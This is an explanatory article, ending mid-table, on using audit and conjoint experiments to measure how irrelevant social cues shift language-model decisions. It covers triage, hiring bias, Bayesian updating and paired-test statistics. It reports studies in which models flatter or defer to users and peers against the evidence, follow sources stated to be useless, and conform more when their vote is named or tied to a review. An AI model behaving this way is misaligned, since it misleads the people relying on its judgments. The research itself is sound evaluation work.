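# Measuring how irrelevant social cues change AI model decisions with audit and conjoint experiments

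## Where do audit and conjoint experiments come from, and why use them on AI models?

Social scientists developed audit studies and conjoint experiments to find out what influences people's decisions. Audit studies look for discrimination, for instance by employers or landlords. Conjoint experiments work out what buyers or voters care about when they choose between options that differ in many ways at once. More recently, researchers have applied the same methods to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model learns patterns from an enormous amount of text and uses them to write a response to a prompt, which is the text it is given, including instructions and any facts or documents attached.

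Suppose someone's calf swells up after a long-haul flight, and they describe the symptoms to a health chatbot and ask how urgent they are. The chatbot has to pick one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. A second prompt is identical except for one added sentence near the top: "My friend said it's nothing serious." Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave prompts like these to OpenAI's consumer health service in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. The template in the study's supplement has a slot for such a remark, which the researchers filled in some versions and left empty in others.

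The leg is equally swollen in both prompts, and the friend reports no symptom that the patient left out. If the model reliably answers "emergency department" to the first prompt and "see a doctor within 24–48 hours" to the second, the remark caused the difference, because nothing else changed. The test can show whether the remark affects the answer even when the right answer is debatable. In the swollen-calf case, the physicians who graded it accepted either answer as reasonable.

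The causal effect of the friend's remark is the difference between the model's answer with the remark and the answer it would have given to the same case without it. The remark is an example of a social cue, meaning text in a prompt that reports what some person or group thinks, says, chose or wants. Researchers study such cues partly because they worry about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate its user beyond what the facts support. A shift towards the friend's opinion is related to sycophancy, but the friend is not the user, so the two may have different causes.

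### Fictitious applicants

Ordinary employment statistics are a poor guide to whether employers discriminate. Employers know things about candidates that surveys don't record, so a hiring gap between Black and white workers who look alike on paper might reflect those things rather than discrimination. In an audit study, researchers avoid this problem by setting up the comparison themselves. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) traces the method back to the civil rights movement. In its older form, two testers who looked and behaved alike, except for race or another sensitive attribute, sought the same kind of job or housing.

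Researchers matched live testers on height, weight, dialect and hairstyle, and trained them for days, but two people still differ in many ways that an interviewer might notice. The testers also knew what the study was for, which could affect how they behaved in the interview. Because testers were expensive, each study had few pairs, so one badly matched pair could largely determine the result.

Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), avoided these problems by sending résumés instead of people, a technique that researchers in Britain had used since around 1970. They took real résumés from job websites, disguised them, and sorted them into higher and lower quality. They used Massachusetts birth certificates to find the names most distinctive of white or African-American babies. They then asked passers-by in Chicago which race they associated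 with each name, and dropped names, such as Maurice and Jerome, that many people did not associate with the expected race. They usually answered each job advertisement with four résumés, two of each quality, and randomly chose which résumé in each quality band got an African-American-sounding name.

The same résumé went out under a white-sounding name to some employers and an African-American-sounding name to others. No employer received both versions, since that would have revealed the experiment. With 4,870 résumés and more than 1,300 advertisements, other differences between the two groups evened out. White-sounding names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time, compared with 6.45 percent for African-American-sounding names. This gap of 3.2 percentage points was about as large as the effect of eight extra years of experience.

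For 88 percent of advertisements, the employer treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody. About 8.4 percent of employers favoured the white-sounding names and 3.5 percent favoured the African-American-sounding ones, so the overall gap is a net effect of decisions in both directions.

Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged that their study measured callbacks, not job offers, and that some employers may never have noticed the name or thought about race. A name can also suggest social class, so even a two-word change can convey more than one piece of information. To test whether class explained the results, they compared each name's callback rate with the education of mothers who gave their children that name, and found little relationship.

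Nearly two decades later, Kline, Rose and Walters ran the same kind of experiment in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), at a scale large enough to measure discrimination at individual companies. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 Fortune 500 firms, sampling up to 125 entry-level jobs per firm, each in a different county. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the lost replies. The researchers could identify 23 firms as discriminating while limiting the expected share of wrongly identified firms to 5 percent.

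Their result for sex is perhaps the more useful one for studying AI models. Men and women did equally well on average, but only because some firms favoured men and others favoured women, and these differences cancelled out. Detecting this required testing each firm repeatedly.

### Many attributes at once

An audit of this kind changes one thing, or at most a few. Conjoint experiments were developed to measure how much each of many features contributes to an overall judgment. The name comes from "conjoint measurement", a branch of 1960s mathematical psychology. Green and Vithala Rao described how marketing researchers could use it in a 1971 paper, which Green looked back on in *This Week's Citation Classic* (1986). The method appealed to them because it is much easier to have customers judge hypothetical cars or hotels on paper than to build prototypes (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues,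 2019, *Conjoint Survey Experiments*). Respondents rated dozens of printed product descriptions, and the analyst inferred from the ratings how much each feature counted. Sociologists developed a similar method, called factorial surveys, in the 1970s.

Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto introduced the version of the conjoint experiment now standard in political science in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). They objected that ordinary survey experiments often change several things at once, which makes it impossible to separate their effects. In a 2008 experiment, for example, respondents read a news story about an immigrant who was either Russian or Mexican, and his face, name and country of origin all changed together. If opinions shifted, researchers could not tell which of the three was responsible. Each of the three also suggests other traits, such as religion and level of education.

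Prompts run into the same difficulty. Suppose the added sentence were "My friend, who has been a nurse for twenty years, is certain it's nothing serious." It combines a reassuring opinion, a professional qualification and an expression of certainty, so comparing a pair of prompts with and without it would measure only their combined effect. Changing one component at a time would separate the effects, but each experiment would cover only one component, and a respondent with only one thing to look at may react to it differently than in a realistic case with a dozen things to weigh.

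Hainmueller and colleagues instead randomised every attribute at once. In one of their experiments, American respondents chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates. A computer randomly drew each candidate's religion, education, profession, income, race, age, sex and military record. Six of these attributes had six possible values and two had two, which makes 186,624 possible candidates, far more than any survey could show. The experiment can still measure the effect of each attribute because the draws are independent. Candidates who had served in the military, for example, have on average the same mix of ages, incomes and religions as those who had not. Any difference in how often respondents chose the two groups is therefore the effect of military service, averaged over the candidates' other attributes. This is called the average marginal component effect, or AMCE.

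A single pair of prompts measures the effect of a friend's remark for only one patient, one set of symptoms and one wording of the remark, so it can't show whether the effect would hold if any of these changed. It also provides no other effect for comparison. In a conjoint experiment, all the attributes can influence the same choice, so a researcher can test whether a friend's opinion or a laboratory result has the larger effect.

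Some experiments fall between the audit and conjoint designs. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested every combination of four two-level factors (a friend's or relative's remark, an obstacle to getting care, race and sex), which gave 16 versions of each of their 60 case descriptions. That is more than the pair of versions in a simple audit, but it covers a much narrower range than a full conjoint experiment.

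### A language model as the subject

Older hiring software learned to score applicants from past human ratings. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024) observe in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* that a language model resembles a human evaluator because it needs only a job description and an instruction. An experimenter can therefore send it the same fictitious applications that once went to personnel departments. Testing a model instead of an employer changes the experiment in several ways, most of which help the experimenter.

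The largest advantage of testing a model is that researchers can give the same subject the same test twice. A recruiter may remember the first résumé when judging the second, but a model carries nothing over between conversations if the experimenter starts each trial in a new one and the service has no memory feature switched on. Lippens (2024), in *Computer says 'no'*, could therefore submit CVs that were identical except for the name, with no risk that ChatGPT would recognise the duplicate or that one candidate would affect its rating of another. This largely removes an old obstacle in causal inference. A person can face a given decision for the first time only once, so researchers normally have to use other people's behaviour to estimate what that person would have done under the other condition.

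Trials on AI models are also faster. Bertrand and Mullainathan took most of a year to send fewer than 5,000 résumés, while Lippens ran 34,560 combinations of vacancy and CV through an AI model in about eight hours in June 2023.

Researchers control almost all of the input when they reach a model through its programming interface, because they write the whole prompt and choose the settings. They have less control in a consumer product. Ramaswamy and colleagues, for example, used the ordinary ChatGPT website and had to accept OpenAI's settings. Even researchers who write the whole prompt can't control what a model has already learned. Gaebler and colleagues audited ratings of applicants to a racially diverse Texas school district, and they worried that the model's background knowledge of the district might explain their results. They ran the test again with the name of a mostly white district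 in West Virginia and found the same pattern.

Chance variation in a language model's responses makes these experiments harder. The model writes its response piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and then draws one. The sampling temperature controls how much chance affects the draw. At a low temperature, the model nearly always picks the most probable piece, while at a higher one it picks less likely pieces more often. The same prompt can produce "emergency department" on one run and "within 24–48 hours" on another, even when no friend is involved.

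Researchers usually account for random variation in a model's answers by repeating each prompt. Salinas and colleagues ran every combination of 42 prompt templates and 40 names 100 times, for 168,000 responses. Ramaswamy and colleagues collected only one response to each version of each case, so a changed answer for any one patient could be due to chance. Their evidence is the pattern across many cases.

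The first audits of language models varied names, as résumé audits had. Lippens had ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) score applicants for Belgian vacancies from 1 to 100. The ethnicity a name suggested affected the score more than the sex it suggested. Salinas and colleagues asked GPT-4 and other models for advice beyond hiring, such as what to offer for a used car or who would win a chess match. The advice was least favourable for names associated with Black women. Gaebler and colleagues rewrote 801 real teaching applications under names of different races and sexes and had eight models rate them. The models gave moderately higher ratings to women than to men and, in general, to minority applicants than to white ones.

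The early audits disagreed even about the direction of the bias. They used different tasks and different models, all of which have since been replaced by newer ones. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the paired-résumé method of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 models and found that the direction of the bias reversed across model generations. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) argue in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that such results depend more on how the audit is constructed than on demographic bias. The same experimental logic applies when a friend's opinion replaces the applicant's name, but the experiment then tests whether a model's judgments shift toward someone else's view rather than whether it treats people unequally.

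Researchers also run conjoint experiments on language models for an unrelated purpose, to save the cost of human respondents. In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) gave models the demographic profiles of participants in six published conjoint studies, along with the choices those participants had faced. The models often matched how popular individual attributes were and sometimes got the direction of an effect right. They were poor at predicting the size of effects, differences between subgroups and individual choices, and the researchers concluded that the models are not reliable substitutes for people.

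We can set aside that use of models here. It treats a model as a low-cost substitute for people, so it works only as well as the model resembles them. When a patient acts on a chatbot's advice, or a company acts on a model's ranking of applicants, the model's own decision matters, whether or not any human would have made the same one.

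## When is a social cue irrelevant to a decision?

In a résumé audit, the experimenter knows beforehand what a fair result looks like, because an applicant's race should not affect a hiring score. Law and fairness exclude race even if it correlates with something the employer cares about. They don't exclude other people's opinions, which are often evidence. A doctor who reconsiders a diagnosis because a colleague disagrees may be doing the job well. Likewise, a model that shifts its answer toward a friend's opinion about a swollen calf isn't necessarily making a mistake, since the friend may have seen the leg.

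A social cue is irrelevant to a decision if it carries no information about the right decision given everything else in the prompt. An experimenter has to show this before calling such a shift an error. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to medical triage, the sorting of patients by urgency. The patient's underlying condition determines the correct urgency, and communication style only changes how the symptoms sound, so the same condition should get the same rating in any style. But a model reads only the patient's messages, and style, though irrelevant once the condition is clear, can help the model infer it. For example, "Worst pain ever" could come from a hypochondriac with a minor ailment or an accurate reporter in a critical state, and knowing the patient's style helps to tell them apart.

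### How far should an opinion move a decision?

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence, provides a benchmark. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and a model is 70 percent sure of A. A peer who is right 80 percent of the time says B. The peer worked independently, so the peer's mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

Imagine 100 questions like this. A is correct on 70 of them, and the peer wrongly says B on 14 of those. B is correct on the other 30, and the peer says so on 24. The peer therefore says B 38 times in all, and A is correct on only 14 of those occasions:

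P(A | peer says B) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 0.37

The model's confidence in A should fall from 70 to about 37 percent, so it should switch to B. A test that counted every switch as a failure would penalise this correct response.

If the peer is right 50 percent of the time, the same calculation gives 0.35 / 0.50, so confidence in A stays at 70 percent and the peer's opinion is irrelevant. A peer who is right only 20 percent of the time is informative, because disagreement from someone who is usually wrong should raise confidence in A to about 90 percent.

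How far a model should move also depends on its initial confidence. A model that was 95 percent sure of A should drop only to 83 percent when a peer who is right 80 percent of the time disagrees, and should keep its answer. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models were more likely to go along with a unanimous wrong answer when they had been less confident in their own. Bayes' rule predicts this pattern, so it isn't a defect in itself.

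More peers add evidence only if they reach their answers independently. A second peer who is right 80 percent of the time and chose B independently should lower confidence in A further, to about 13 percent, but one who copied the first peer should not change it. Prompts rarely include information about whether peers answered independently.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, use Bayes' rule as a standard for judging models, without assuming that models follow it. They also judge a change of answer by the evidence available beforehand, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct. In the example above, switching to B is the better choice even though it will be wrong 37 percent of the time.

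Models also misjudge evidence that has nothing to do with other people. Samanta and colleagues showed models a series of coin flips and compared their predictions with the Bayesian answer. Smaller models often stayed too close to 50 percent, while larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 100. A model's overreaction to a peer may therefore be part of a general difficulty in weighing evidence.

### Evidence or pressure to agree

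People sometimes agree with others for reasons unrelated to accuracy. In 1955, the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished treating other people's judgments as evidence (informational influence) from going along with a group to gain acceptance or avoid conflict (normative influence). Most conformity tests on language models use questions with correct answers, where the two influences are hard to separate.

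In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) separated them using a question with no correct answer. They told six models that they were in a 20-person meeting voting on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. Each prompt gave the model a private preference for one fruit and said that its peers preferred the other. The researchers then changed a sentence about the situation and measured how often the model voted with its peers.

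To test normative influence, the researchers compared a secret ballot with one that showed everyone the model's name and vote. Four of the six models conformed more when the ballot was named. Five of the six conformed more when also told that the vote would count in a performance review than when told it would not. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but reacted strongly to the review. To test informational influence, the researchers told the models that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. This also raised conformity in five models.

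Colleagues' wishes are a good reason to choose a fruit for a shared room, so a model that votes with them gives little evidence that an irrelevant cue swayed it. Comparing the named and secret ballots avoids this problem because the colleagues' wishes are the same in both. The performance review is harder to interpret because it gives the model an incentive within the scenario, and a model that responds to it may just be playing its assigned role. Each condition had 120 runs, but several models ran at a temperature of zero, so the repeats add little evidence.

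Bito and colleagues also tested shirt colour, which gives no information about fruit. The prompt described earlier meetings in which a speaker in a green shirt had repeatedly won the group's support. A different speaker, wearing either green or yellow, then recommended a fruit. Three models followed the recommendation more often when the new speaker wore green, one did so more often when the speaker wore yellow, and two never followed it. This is weak evidence that a speaker can gain influence by sharing a meaningless attribute with someone influential.

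Being observed by the user seems to matter less on factual questions. Shapira and colleagues gave four recent OpenAI and Anthropic models a user's wrong answer and told them either that the user would see their reply or that only a private grader would. The wrong answer had a similar effect in both cases. Both versions of the prompt said that only factual correctness counted, which may have weakened any social pressure.

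Researchers can also keep the opinion the same and change who holds it. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) asked models for probabilities in uncertain tasks, such as predicting how a negotiation would end, with no opinion, a third party's opinion or the user's own. For GPT-4o-mini, a third party's opinion produced about four-fifths of the shift that the user's opinion did. For the smallest Llama model, almost all of the shift appeared only when the opinion was the user's. This additional shift is a better candidate for sycophancy than the total, although a user may also know things that a third party does not.

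Neither kind of influence requires a model to want approval. Models face no social penalty in such tests. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) suggest in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* that models defer to experts because they have learned to treat the expert label as strong evidence.

### Four ways to make a cue irrelevant

The most direct way to make a social cue irrelevant is to say in the prompt that its source knows nothing useful. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) gave two small models four-option questions and told them which option a "predictor" with a stated accuracy had chosen. A predictor that is right 25 percent of the time on such questions does no better than guessing, so its choice should have no effect. Yet the rate of choosing the named option rose from 49 to 72 percent for Gemma and from 49 to 85 percent for Qwen. When the prompt put the predictor's accuracy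 at 0 percent, which rules out the named option, the models still chose it 73 and 79 percent of the time.

The weakness of this method is that the model may not believe what the prompt stipulates, or may not act on it. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Ashkinaze and colleagues with the distinction between misjudging a source's reliability and failing to use a correct judgment of it. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found signs of the second problem. It told models to disregard untrustworthy sources and to answer "I don't know" if they had nothing better, but every model had an error rate above 35 percent. The models did much better on a related task, which suggests they could recognise poor sources but still copied from them.

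Some doubt may be reasonable about a prompt's claim that a remark's source makes it irrelevant. People seldom pass on an opinion they consider worthless, so including the remark can suggest that it matters.

The models that Guo and colleagues tested have only about two billion parameters, and larger models vary. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) told models which option a source had chosen and that the source was "correct" 20, 50 or 90 percent of the time. The source's choice was always wrong. They counted how often models switched to that option after answering correctly without the cue.

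| Model | 20% accurate | 50% accurate | 90% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

Claude and Gemma largely ignored the poor source and followed the good one more often, while Qwen treated them alike. Even the source that was right 20 percent of the time was slightly useful, because these questions usually have ten options and random guessing would be right about 10 percent of the time.

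A second method is to choose at random which answer the cue supports. The cue then has no connection with the truth across the experiment. But the model sees only one prompt and does not know about the random draw, so to the model, a report that an expert chose option C would normally be good evidence. Ravikiran and Vohra did not tell the models that the cues were wrong, and they accordingly say that following a cue does not prove irrationality. Randomisation can show that the cue caused the change, but not that the change was unreasonable. The same limit applies to the study by Ramaswamy and colleagues, where the researchers added the friend's remark regardless of the patient's condition.

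Experimenters can instead use a source or attribute with no bearing on the case, such as a pet or a shirt colour. Guo and colleagues attributed answers to "my dog", and the models shifted about as much as they did for "my friend". One Qwen model wrote in its reasoning, "I must trust the Dog's intuition." An absurd source has no plausible expertise, but the prompt still suggests a particular answer, which the model may repeat regardless of who gave it. A control prompt that keeps the answer but removes the speaker measures this effect, which *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) calls the speaker-free floor. Attributes can also gain meaning from the rest of the prompt, as the green shirt did.

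The last method is to supply evidence that settles the matter, such as a definitive laboratory result. If the evidence makes A 99.9 percent certain, disagreement from a peer who is right 80 percent of the time should reduce that only to 99.6 percent. The method works only if the model identifies the evidence as decisive. It also restricts the experiment to easy cases, where a cue is least likely to change the answer. Zhu and colleagues found that one Llama model conformed more in the academic subjects where it was less accurate, so a test limited to easy cases could miss most of the effect.

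Experimenters can combine the methods into a stronger test by randomising which answer the cue supports and varying the source's stated accuracy from chance upwards. A model that weighs opinions well should ignore the cue when the source's accuracy is at chance and follow it more often as accuracy rises. Gemma and Qwen instead followed the source almost regardless of its stated accuracy. When Guo and colleagues raised that accuracy from 5 to 95 percent, Gemma's rate of choosing the option the source named rose only from 71 to 75 percent, and Qwen's from 84 to 94 percent.

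### Changes for better and for worse

A study that looks only at questions a model first answered correctly can find only harmful changes. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measured both harmful and beneficial changes. Four models each answered a question, read the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. A change was harmful if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and beneficial if it turned a wrong answer into a correct one.

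Harmful revisions rose from 15.6 percent when peers disagreed among themselves to 62.9 percent when six peers were all wrong. Beneficial revisions rose from 32.7 percent when peers disagreed to 51.5 percent when six peers were all correct. The researchers note that beneficial revisions were measured on questions the model initially got wrong, which were probably harder, so the two increases are not perfectly comparable.

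Both counts are necessary to see that Gemma-2-9B mostly ignored its peers, that Qwen2.5-7B mostly followed them, and that neither was good at telling when the peers were right. When all the peers were wrong, Gemma abandoned a correct answer only 18.4 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for Qwen. When all the peers were right, Gemma corrected its own mistakes only 5 percent of the time, compared with 98.2 percent for Qwen. The first count alone would make Gemma look far better. Sorting good revisions from bad ones afterwards is difficult because, as *One Axis, No Brake* (2026) argues, it requires the model to know whether its own answer was correct.

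A model that never responded to other people would pass every test of harmful conformity, but it would also ignore useful corrections. Shapira and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21 percent of the time, compared with 78 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the suggestion came from a credible source, the rates were 27 percent for Opus and 98 percent for Sonnet. On half of the questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was correct.

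Pressure can even improve an answer by accident. Atwell and colleagues used each model's own stated probabilities to calculate how far it should have moved in response to other evidence, leaving out the user's opinion. Adding that opinion generally pushed a model closer to the Bayesian answer if it had moved too little, but usually made the error worse if it had already moved too far. Averaging over both groups can hide most of the effect.

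Training a model to resist unsupported pressure can also make it less likely to accept evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained models to keep correct answers when a user objected without giving a reason. On one fact-checking dataset, this cut a Llama model's rate of giving in by 32.9 percentage points. But its rate of correcting a wrong answer after seeing a supporting note fell by 53.7 points, or 48.9 when the user presented the note as their own view. Training the Llama model on both skills together worked better, improving both on three of four datasets, but a Qwen model improved on both skills on only one dataset.

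## How does a paired test measure the effect of one cue?

A paired test measures how much a cue that should not matter changes a model's decisions. Researchers take a base case, the task text that stays fixed, and give the model two versions that differ only in the cue. The test compares each case only with itself, so differences between cases, such as how qualified an applicant is or how sick a patient is, cancel out.

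Suppose a company asks a model whether to interview each of its job applicants. The cue is a bystander's remark, "My neighbour hasn't read this but thinks we should say yes," which is similar to the friend's reassurance in the ChatGPT Health experiment.

### Building the two versions

The base cases should resemble the decisions researchers want to study, and they must allow the cue to change the decision. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, asked models to rate the pain of fictional patients whose race and sex varied. In a pilot, the case text included the patient's own pain score, and two of the four models returned that score every time. Race and sex could not affect a copied number, so the researchers removed the score.

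The two versions in a paired test should differ only in the cue being tested. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made male and female versions of 2,484 anonymous résumés, and five models estimated higher average salaries for the male versions. But the male versions also used words such as "decisive", and the female versions words such as "empathetic". The researchers then varied the wording separately on 300 résumés. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for only about a third to three-fifths of the gap.

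A single name or sentence can also have an effect unrelated to the cue being tested. Young and Matthews used two names for white men, Greg Baker and Todd Walsh. On a scale from 0 to 10, one Gemma model rated other patients' pain 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's on average, but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the study, the effect of his particular name would have looked like a difference between groups. A study of remarks needs several wordings for the same reason.

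Adding a remark also lengthens the prompt, which may affect the answer regardless of the remark's content. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) asked GPT-4o to recommend one of two closely matched products. When they added a neutral factual sentence to one description, the model chose that product nearly every time. A control sentence of equal length deals with this problem. Here it could be "My neighbour hasn't read this and is away until next Tuesday." It has the same speaker and word count as the cue but gives no opinion about the applicant.

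The experimenter runs each version several times, always in a new conversation. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, recommend running the versions in random order, since a company can update its model partway through a study. They also report that in their pilot, a model declined one prompt in the reference version, and they sent it again with added explanation. The reference and comparison prompts then differed in more than the patient's description, which spoiled the comparison for the decisions made at that step.

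Coding the decisions is easy if the model must answer "yes" or "no", but researchers need a rule for refusals and unreadable answers. Dropping these could distort the result if one version produces more of them than the other. Young and Matthews had 70 invalid answers out of 58,080 and found no sign that these depended on the patient's identity.

Checking that the model detects the cue also helps, because a result of no effect could otherwise just mean that the model missed it. Gaebler and colleagues asked their models to state the race and sex of the fictitious applicants, and in most cases more than 90 percent of the answers matched the intended race and sex.

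### Counting the changed decisions

Suppose the company tests 200 applications, with one run of each version, and gets these results:

| | With the neighbour's "yes": interview | With the neighbour's "yes": reject |
|---|---|---|
| **Control sentence: interview** | 90 | 10 |
| **Control sentence: reject** | 30 | 70 |

The model would interview 100 of the 200 applicants with the control sentence and 120 with the remark. The share rises from 50 to 60 percent, a net effect of +10 percentage points. This equals the 30 decisions that moved towards the neighbour's opinion minus the 10 that moved away, divided by 200. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it is 40 out of 200, or 20 percent.

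McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the imbalance between 30 and 10. If the remark made no difference, a changed decision would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test therefore ignores the 160 unchanged cases and uses only the 40 changed ones:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400 / 40 = 10

Values of McNemar's statistic above 3.84 are significant at the usual 5 percent level. In 40 tosses, a fair coin would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about once in 450 attempts, so the remark very probably had an effect. If 20 decisions had moved each way, the flip rate would still be 20 percent, but the net effect and McNemar's statistic would both be zero.

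### Changes that happen without a cue

Bellibatlu and colleagues ran 16 fictional patients through a clinical AI agent ten times each to measure noise, the random variation in a model's answers. Pairs of identical runs differed on 8.7 percent of decisions. The rate was 2.2 percent for whether to send a patient to intensive care, but 17.9 percent for whether to be cautious with controlled drugs, a judgment for which the prompt gave no criteria. Across six models, the average rate ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 percent, so researchers need to measure noise for their own model and task.

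In the interview example, suppose two runs of the control version disagree in 12 percent of cases. Then only 8 percentage points of the 20 percent flip rate exceed that noise. The net effect needs no such correction, because random changes go in both directions and cancel out on average.

The 8 points are not the size of the remark's effect, however. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for a yes-or-no decision on a single case,

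expected flip rate = average noise of the two versions + (effect)²

where the effect is the change in the probability of a "yes". If the remark raised that probability by exactly 10 points in every case, it would add only 0.1² = 0.01, or one point, to the flip rate. If the cued version is as noisy as the control, an excess of 8 points means that the remark affects some cases far more than others. For example, it might raise the chance of an interview by 80 points for 25 applicants and do nothing for the other 175. That would produce both the net effect of 10 points and the excess of 8.

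If noise is measured only in the control version, a cue can have a large effect without raising the flip rate above that noise. Suppose a remark raises an applicant's chance of an interview from 60 to 90 percent. Two control runs would disagree 48 percent of the time, but a control run and a cued run would disagree only 42 percent of the time. The flip rate is lower than the control's noise because the remark also makes the answers more consistent.

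Young and Matthews tested 24 model configurations and found that changing the patient's identity altered answers slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt, by a median of half a percentage point. None of their 1,386 comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. On 50 cases written by a clinician, they could rule out differences much above a quarter of a point in pain ratings. Their evidence on opioids was weaker, and for some comparisons they could not rule out differences of about 15 percentage points.

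Setting the sampling temperature to zero doesn't always remove noise. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that it eliminated inconsistent answers in three of four models on their own computer, but a model reached through an outside service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3 percent of comparisons. Temperature zero also changes what the test measures. A cue that raises the probability of a "yes" from 49 to 51 percent hardly matters at normal settings, but at temperature zero it can change the answer every time. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) therefore advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise.

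Some services instead let researchers fix the seed, a number that determines the random draws. If both versions use the same seed, part of the noise may cancel out. Young and Matthews found that this helped with most models that answered directly, but not with those that wrote out long reasoning first.

### Repeated runs are not new cases

Running each version ten times would give the company 2,000 pairs of decisions instead of 200, but not necessarily ten times as much evidence. If the model answered each prompt the same way every time, the changed pairs would number 300 in one direction and 100 in the other. McNemar's statistic would rise from 10 to 100, even though the company had learned nothing new about the effect of the remark.

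Answers to the same case are related, so statisticians treat them as a cluster. Miller separates the uncertainty in an average score into two parts. Applied to the differences within cases, his formula is

variance of the net effect = (variation between cases + noise within a case / number of runs) / number of cases

Adding cases reduces both parts of the variance, but repeating runs reduces only the noise within each case. In Miller's illustration, which uses yes-or-no scores on questions of evenly spread difficulty, using two runs instead of one cuts the variance by a third. Six runs cut it by five-ninths, and no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds. On a real reading test with many questions about each passage, ignoring this clustering made the standard error, a measure of uncertainty, about three times too small.

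The simplest solution is to average the runs within each case and analyse the 200 differences. Another is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the data to see how much the result varies. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, draws whole clusters rather than individual answers.

Neither method makes up for a shortage of cases. Young and Matthews wrote six cases of their own for one part of their study. If a cue has no effect, each case's difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the six cases have 64 equally likely patterns of signs. Even if all six differences had the same sign, the p-value could be no lower than 2/64, or about 0.03, however many times they ran each case. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard formulas for clustered data also become unreliable with small samples.

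A mixed model is a more flexible option. It uses all the individual answers but gives each case its own starting point and its own response to the cue:

log-odds of "yes" = a + uᵢ + (b + vᵢ) × cue

Here "cue" is 1 when the remark is present and 0 otherwise. uᵢ measures how much more or less likely case i is to get a "yes" than a typical case, b is the typical effect of the cue, and vᵢ is how much the effect on case i differs from b. The spread of the vᵢ shows whether the cue has a similar effect on all cases or a large effect on a few. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology argue for this family of models partly because they also estimate how difficult each question is. The models require assumptions about how the uᵢ and vᵢ are distributed, which are hard to check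 with few cases.

### Two odds ratios from the same data

Mixed models usually express a cue's effect as an odds ratio. The odds of an interview are the number of acceptances divided by the number of rejections. In the example, they are 100/100 with the control sentence and 120/80 with the remark, so the pooled odds ratio is 1.5. The within-case odds ratio is 3, because 30 cases were accepted only with the remark and 10 only with the control sentence. The pooled ratio measures the change in odds across the whole set of cases, while the within-case ratio estimates the change for an individual case.

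The pooled odds ratio describes the effect on the whole group of applicants, while the ratio within cases describes the effect on a given application. Suppose a remark triples every applicant's odds of an interview. Half of the applicants start with a 10 percent chance, which rises to 25 percent. The other half start with 90 percent, which rises to about 96 percent. The average chance rises from 50 to 61 percent, so the pooled odds ratio is only about 1.5 rather than 3.

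The gap between the two ratios grows as the cases become more varied, so two studies may report odds ratios of 3 and 1.5 for the same effect. Measuring the effect in percentage points avoids this problem, because the average change within cases always equals the change in the overall percentage.

### Why borderline cases move most

The threshold model is a simple account of how a cue changes decisions. It assumes that the answer is "yes" when

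case strength + cue effect + noise > cut-off

Suppose the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the cue adds 0.5 to every case. The model then predicts the following chances of a "yes":

| Case strength relative to the cut-off | Without the cue | With the cue | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 below | 2.3% | 6.7% | +4.4 points |
| 1 below | 15.9% | 30.9% | +15.0 points |
| At the cut-off | 50.0% | 69.1% | +19.1 points |
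| 1 above | 84.1% | 93.3% | +9.2 points |
| 2 above | 97.7% | 99.4% | +1.7 points |

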